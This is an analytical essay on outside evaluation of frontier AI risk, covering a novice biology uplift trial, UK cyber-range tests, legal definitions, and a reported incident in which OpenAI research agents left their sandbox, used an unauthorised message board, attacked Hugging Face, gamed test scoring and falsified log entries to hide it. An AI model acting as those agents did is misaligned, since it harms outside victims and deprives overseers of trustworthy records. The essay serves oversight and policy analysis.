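In the most discussed version of the biological threat model, a person with some scientific education wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical skill, and follows an AI model's instructions to do the work. They would also need materials, premises and a way to release the pathogen. People disagree about whether the model would make them any better at the laboratory work than the internet would.

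Developers first used written tests to assess whether models could help people make biological weapons. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay published by METR (2026). Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biological tests and found that models had quickly reached top scores on the public ones, but that the implications for the danger were unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that "clearly ruling out" the risks that called for stronger safeguards was no longer possible. The tests could no longer show that a model was safe, nor could high scores establish that a novice could use its advice in a laboratory.

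### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial applies the methods of a drug trial to this question. Researchers recruit people with roughly the skills of the imagined attacker and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Both groups attempt the same laboratory tasks, and the assessors don't know which group produced each sample.

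Random assignment matters because volunteers who chose their own group might differ in ways that affect the result, such as the most determined all choosing the AI. The control group is necessary because a student who succeeds with a chatbot might have done just as well with a video. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Researchers also publicly register their main outcome beforehand, so that they can't measure a dozen things and later present the most striking one as the main outcome.

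Researchers cannot ethically ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so they set tasks that need similar skills but use harmless materials. Virologists then have to judge how strongly success at these tasks suggests that a novice could make a dangerous pathogen.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Half studied biological subjects. All had four hours of training in using AI before a statistician assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

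The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which together represent the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

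| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, those who completed the trial | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and the main result is far above that. The cell result is below 0.05 only among people who attended nearly all the sessions, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks separately.

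But nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, or roughly 14 people and 31, but the work proved much harder than they expected. They later calculated that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

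The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but it still makes a very large effect from the AI models tested unlikely. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that AI helped people get further even when they didn't finish.

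Records of the participants' activity help explain this. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people using AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, so they may not have used it as well as they could have.

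The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Who paid, and who supplied the models

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with outside co-authors, including one from METR. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which funds work to prevent pandemics; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design or running of the trial. They also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon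 for help with design and operations.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Customers can't normally switch these off for themselves.

The trial's design left little room for anyone to arrange its reassuring result, though a developer might well prefer that result. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers, staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them, and the researchers wrote their analysis code before learning who was in which group. They have published the code, so a statistician who suspects them of favouring their funders can look for errors. Nobody can do the same with the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

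### What outside experts can establish

Under this definition of the danger, the relevant experts include people who had little part in the dispute about research acceleration. The trial's advisers were specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security. Virologists can judge whether a task resembles the difficult part of making a pathogen, and biosecurity officials can judge which kinds of attacker are plausible. Trial statisticians can estimate how large an effect the study could have missed. They can do all of this without a developer's research records.

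The trial's most lasting contribution may be its control group's result. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how often novices would succeed without AI, so they could not say what a success with AI meant. According to METR, the trial surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had tried to predict its result, and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

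Estimating the risk to the public from a laboratory result takes another kind of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. Such outbreaks are too rare for anyone to check the doubling against experience. But a developer would also have had to guess at it, and the forecasters had a public measurement to reason from.

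### Old models and restricted ones

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people more than a year. The METR researcher who helped run it thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise such work, since a leading set of written biology questions cost more. Timing is harder to fix, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. They launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, even the newest models in the trial were six months old.

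The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Adding a model to a trial costs little once the participants and laboratory are in place. The plan would work for a model that stays on a company's own computers, because the company could tighten its safeguards if a trial later found a problem. It would work much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take back downloaded copies.

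Testing a current model may also require its developer's permission. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still refused work in fields such as virology that could serve either medicine or weapons. A trial using that version would partly measure the filters, and would show less about what an attacker could do after getting past them.

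Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. There are good reasons not to give such a model to everyone who says they are running a trial, but restricting access lets Anthropic decide who can test its best model properly.

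Some of the evidence exists only in company logs. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an eleven-month lapse that the company had disclosed in its August risk report. Researchers can use a trial to measure how much a model helps a student, but they can't use it to find out who has already asked for help or whether the filters were running at the time.

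### What governments keep secret

Governments hold other evidence about the danger, such as intelligence about who wants biological weapons and what has stopped them. A 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk shows how badly government control of evidence can limit outside experts. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading independent authority on biological weapons, considered that explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city, interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The team already had the skill to solve the case but needed access to the city.

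Researchers also withhold details. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that public reports on biological tests describe the method and include a sample question, but remove hazardous details such as the name of the virus. This is sensible, though a virologist will find it harder to judge whether the question was good without knowing which virus it concerns.

This kind of secrecy gives more authority to officials and advisers with security clearances. It does not particularly favour AI developers, who, like the public, have no automatic right to see intelligence files. The public may end up trusting people whose evidence it can't see, but those people work for governments.

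### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an assessment from April 2026, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. The participants in the Active Site trial had similar backgrounds. A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

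The company already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so the dispute is now about CB-2, for which a trial with novices is much less useful. A comparable trial would need teams of experts, who are harder to recruit. The researchers would also have to decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and would need stricter oversight because of what the experts might discover.

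Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty". In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

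Anthropic based part of its reasoning on exercises in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running calculations, but poor at judging what was new or which technical details mattered.

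Other findings from the same exercises were less reassuring. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacterial virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without Mythos they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed. These are estimates of what would have happened without AI, whereas a trial would have measured it with a control group. Such estimates can be wrong, as in METR's 2025 experiment, where programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, so their reports may understate what it can do.

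Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher score would have counted as crossing it. He expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' present weaknesses, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". If the scores rise a little with each model, the company can reasonably call every increase modest and never reach an obvious point at which to stop.

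Anthropic also writes the biological weapons threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version among that summer's policy changes. The company's threshold for research acceleration includes a number, a factor of 2, that METR could compare with its own estimate. A virologist who thought Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.2 would have no such number to use.

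## Cyberattacks: government tests and evidence held by victims

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons because researchers can build a computer network, let a model attack it and see whether the model gets in. They don't have to find a harmless substitute for the dangerous step or train volunteers for a summer. Real attacks also leave evidence outside the company that made the model. Victims have records of what happened on their own computers and may have good reason to publish them.

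### A network with no planted weakness

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, tests models on simulated company networks that it calls cyber ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results for its hardest range so far, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network that had passed a security review and had "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The models therefore had to find their own way in, rather than a known weakness that the designers had left for them.

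The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. It also reports that the institute expected the network to remain unsolved for some time. Both Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. For comparison, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives results from two of the institute's earlier networks.

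| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

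The result in the last row is unlikely to be luck. A model that got into this network only three times in four would have about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.75¹²). But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. The institute put the median cost at $168 per run, so twelve runs would cost about $2,000, roughly a thousandth of the cost of the trial with novice biologists. Building the network was the expensive part, but the institute can reuse it for the next model. It was therefore able to publish its results about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

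The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards against cyberattack were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The institute turned the safeguards off to measure what the model can do rather than how well OpenAI restrains it. The lack of defenders is a more serious limit, since a security team might notice an intruder long before five hours had passed. The institute can correct the setup error and repeat the test, because it owns the network.

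Before the test result had been repeated, the National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### How the test bore on OpenAI's own rating

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. It later rated both Astra models Critical, and the institute said its results supported that rating.

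The evidence better supports the second part of the definition, because Zero Energy was a well-protected target with no planned solution. The first part requires many real systems, so one simulated network isn't enough to establish it.

OpenAI wrote this threshold, but the institute did not need OpenAI's research records to form its own view. If OpenAI had rated the models lower, the institute could still have published twelve successes out of twelve and left the company to explain them. The institute can also test rival companies' models on the same network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute tested GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026 and concluded that the recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. The perplexity scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published don't allow a comparison between companies'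 models.

The institute needed OpenAI to supply the models without their safeguards, and it can't test a model that a developer doesn't share. In July 2026, most of the agents that attacked a real company ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Hugging Face notices first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the model-hosting company's infrastructure that week. The company had detected the attack itself and analysed it largely with its own AI. It reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

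OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, using computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the following account comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI |
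| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym test, which they decided not to stop | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system and shut it down, then resumed testing on 7 July | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data | Both companies |
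| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents again | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compared records and found that they matched | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible | The public |

The companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents through evidence each had collected separately. OpenAI found login credentials for Hugging Face among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had earlier asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected it, without knowing that its own agents were the attackers.

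OpenAI might have made the connection without Hugging Face's records, because it had the stolen credentials. But the victim had already published an account of the attack by then, so OpenAI could not have treated it as a purely internal matter.

### Contradicting the developer

In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had found the unusual activity internally, but it did not say when. Hugging Face then published a timeline with exact dates for the attack (Fortune, 2026). Reuters reported that the break-in ran from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until several days later. According to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's August report confirmed Reuters' account on both points, giving the same dates for the break-in and saying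 the company made the connection on 20 July, a week after it ended.

Outsiders also found activity that OpenAI had missed. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal said that researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). The agents had left them on public websites over several weeks, and Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had failed to notice (letter text, Capitol Releases). Researchers later reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites that OpenAI had not disclosed (The Next Web, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The researchers could find these posts without OpenAI's permission because the agents had put them on other people's websites.

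No other company had a second set of records that could be used to correct Anthropic's account of its research speed in this way. METR could correct the account only because Anthropic had shown it the private report.

In the July incident, the agents attacked Hugging Face but also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and on 19 July they gained administrator control over part of it. No outside company had a record of the OpenAI break-in, and OpenAI kept it out of METR's investigation. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of it, whereas both companies have described the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is also the only source for the warnings in May and June, which might have prevented the whole incident if OpenAI had acted on them.

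An attack on somebody else's computers may also be a crime or grounds for a lawsuit, so people outside the company could use legal powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its evidence. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and objected that OpenAI's report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A nonprofit sued OpenAI in California, and Bloomberg has reported that the European Commission plans its own investigation. Speeding up research doesn't break any such law, and nobody can sue over it as a victim.

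An agency with these powers may lack the expertise to use them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR.

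Victims can also provide only the evidence they are able to collect. Hugging Face is an AI company with a capable security team. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette could describe it without asking any AI developer. But he also said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Such a utility might never know that an AI system had attacked it. Senator Andy Kim worried at the same hearing that companies may never report many of these incidents.

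### METR's six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

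The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for what they wanted. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set, which led them to revise and expand the report.

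About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The public had previously thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network. That test would have given little warning of what hundreds of agents, most of them running on another model, could do together.

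The three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. Because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no sign of this. A second team could check by using a different model on the same transcripts, but OpenAI has not published them.

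OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They also admit they were concerned that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason for this concern, because they would not need an invitation.

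Members of Congress criticized the arrangement. In a follow-up letter, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the records. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. He was close to right about the data, because although the formal scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

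### What an investigator would need

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, six of which resemble questions in the proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the ExploitGym test had itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement does not include three other questions from the proposal, which are harder to answer from transcripts alone.

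| Question | Evidence it calls for | What METR had in August |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and what reasons did they write down? | Messages and full transcripts | Nearly all of them for the main week |
| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Logs from other tests and from training | One transcript from before 6 July |
| Would the agents do something worse in other circumstances? | The model itself, for new experiments | No access to the main model |
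| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Training records and earlier versions of the model | Not in scope, and OpenAI redacted some details of the training |

OpenAI said that it had blocked all access to the main model after the incident, even for its own researchers. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it also prevents experiments that could show what the model would do in a similar situation.

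An investigator also needs records that the agents could not have altered. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs. At least 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsified entries. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out. METR has since argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

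*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) opens with the statement that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". The subcommittee had invited Altman, who declined to appear. The senators therefore heard about OpenAI's agents from Painter, whose organisation had relied mostly on data that OpenAI chose to share.

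### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed. From its records, the company could tell what each action did to its computers, but it had to rely on the agents' developer to learn what had led them to attack. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that companies like OpenAI could "analyze the agent logs and traces" to see what their agents had been doing.

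OpenAI at first reported that its agents broke in to steal answers to the hacking exercises. After reading the agents' reasoning in the logs, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to find out how the test was scored. The agents had looked for ways to cheat because many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without attacking anyone.

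This only partly explains the attack, because other models might have given up on an impossible exercise. OpenAI reports that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also reports that the agents that set up the July message board came from a model trained while an earlier unauthorised board was in use. They may have learned the habit during that training, but METR could not investigate this, and outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the training.

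The law could make the agents' reasons matter less for deciding who pays. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that criminal laws usually depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts by itself. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability where agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay for the damage regardless of intent or carelessness. A victim would then need to prove only the damage and whose agents had caused it, much as statistics replaced proof of intent in Stone's example of racial discrimination. Hugging Face's records, which include the name of an OpenAI server, would provide much of that proof.

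Preventing another attack still requires knowing why this one happened, and the written reasoning that METR relied on may not stay readable. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand.

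## How California and the European Union define catastrophic AI risk

Strict liability applies only after somebody has suffered damage. California and the European Union have also passed laws meant to work earlier, by making developers look for serious dangers and report what they find. Each law's definition of the danger affects what a company must record, who may read it and whether anyone can punish the company for getting it wrong.

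### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and an analysis for the California Assembly described the replacement as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

The full text appears in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion must be damaged or lost. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

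- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The limits are low compared with those in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, which were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the "single incident" rule excludes most wider social harms. For example, it would not cover a million people losing their jobs to AI over ten years. A fall in share prices would not count either, because the law excludes losses in equity value.

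The law also excludes information from a model if people can already find it in much the same form outside AI models. The novice biology trial included an internet-only group to test something similar, so outside researchers can produce evidence that matters under the law.

The definition does not include research automation. If a company's AI designed a successor that escaped and killed 51 people, the escape would count, but the faster research that led to it would be only a contributing cause. The law would treat the research as a catastrophic risk only if the developer foresaw the whole chain of events.

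California's law may cover fewer models than its drafters expected. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that. If McCandlish's figures include all the training that the law counts, some of the world's most capable models are not frontier models under California law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

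### What California's officials receive

Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the companies' internal use of their models and describe their approach to using outside assessors, although the law does not require them to hire any.

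When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outsiders took part in them. Sharing a model with another organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as a release. The company also sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

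A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model and loss of control of a model count only if they kill or injure someone. OpenAI's agents physically injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not count as loss of control. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured. The agents' interference with logs might qualify, but someone would have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

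The public sees little of this. Companies can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. California's public records law does not apply to incident reports or the summaries on internal use. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the internal-use summaries. Starting in 2027, the state must publish annual, anonymised accounts of incidents and employees' reports, but it does not have to publish any on internal use, where evidence of research automation would be.

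Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer that follows its own framework and honestly underestimates a danger has probably done nothing illegal. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

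California's AI law bars companies from punishing an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections also apply to AI models below the 10²⁶ limit, but they cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who notices that experiments are finishing in half the time may not be one of them, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Neither law protects an employee for making such a report to a journalist or an organisation like METR.

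### Systemic risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the "value chain", meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people who use what they build.

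The European Union's definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so it can include discrimination or damage to democracy. It fits research automation less well, because it covers risks that can spread through the value chain, and faster research inside one company has no value chain until the company sells a product of that research.

*Article 51* sets the main test for which models carry the extra duties. The European Commission presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It can also designate a model trained with fewer operations and change the EU threshold as technology develops.

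The details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. According to Georgetown University's CSET, a company must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks from its own models.

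An appendix to the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. It also names self-improvement, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, as possible sources of loss of control. European law thus treats automated research as making another danger more likely, as most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed did.

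The chapter has stronger rules on outside evaluation than California's law. A company that signs it must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe in that respect or the company searched early and openly for evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Once the model is on the market, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including versions with few safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings in good faith. Those evaluators could measure how well a model performs research tasks, but the chapter gives them no right to the staff records and experiment logs that METR used at Anthropic.

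The main document the company must give the Commission is a report on each model's risks. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this report is due before the model goes on the market. Reports of serious incidents have shorter deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### The Commission's powers and its panel of experts

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, reports that the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

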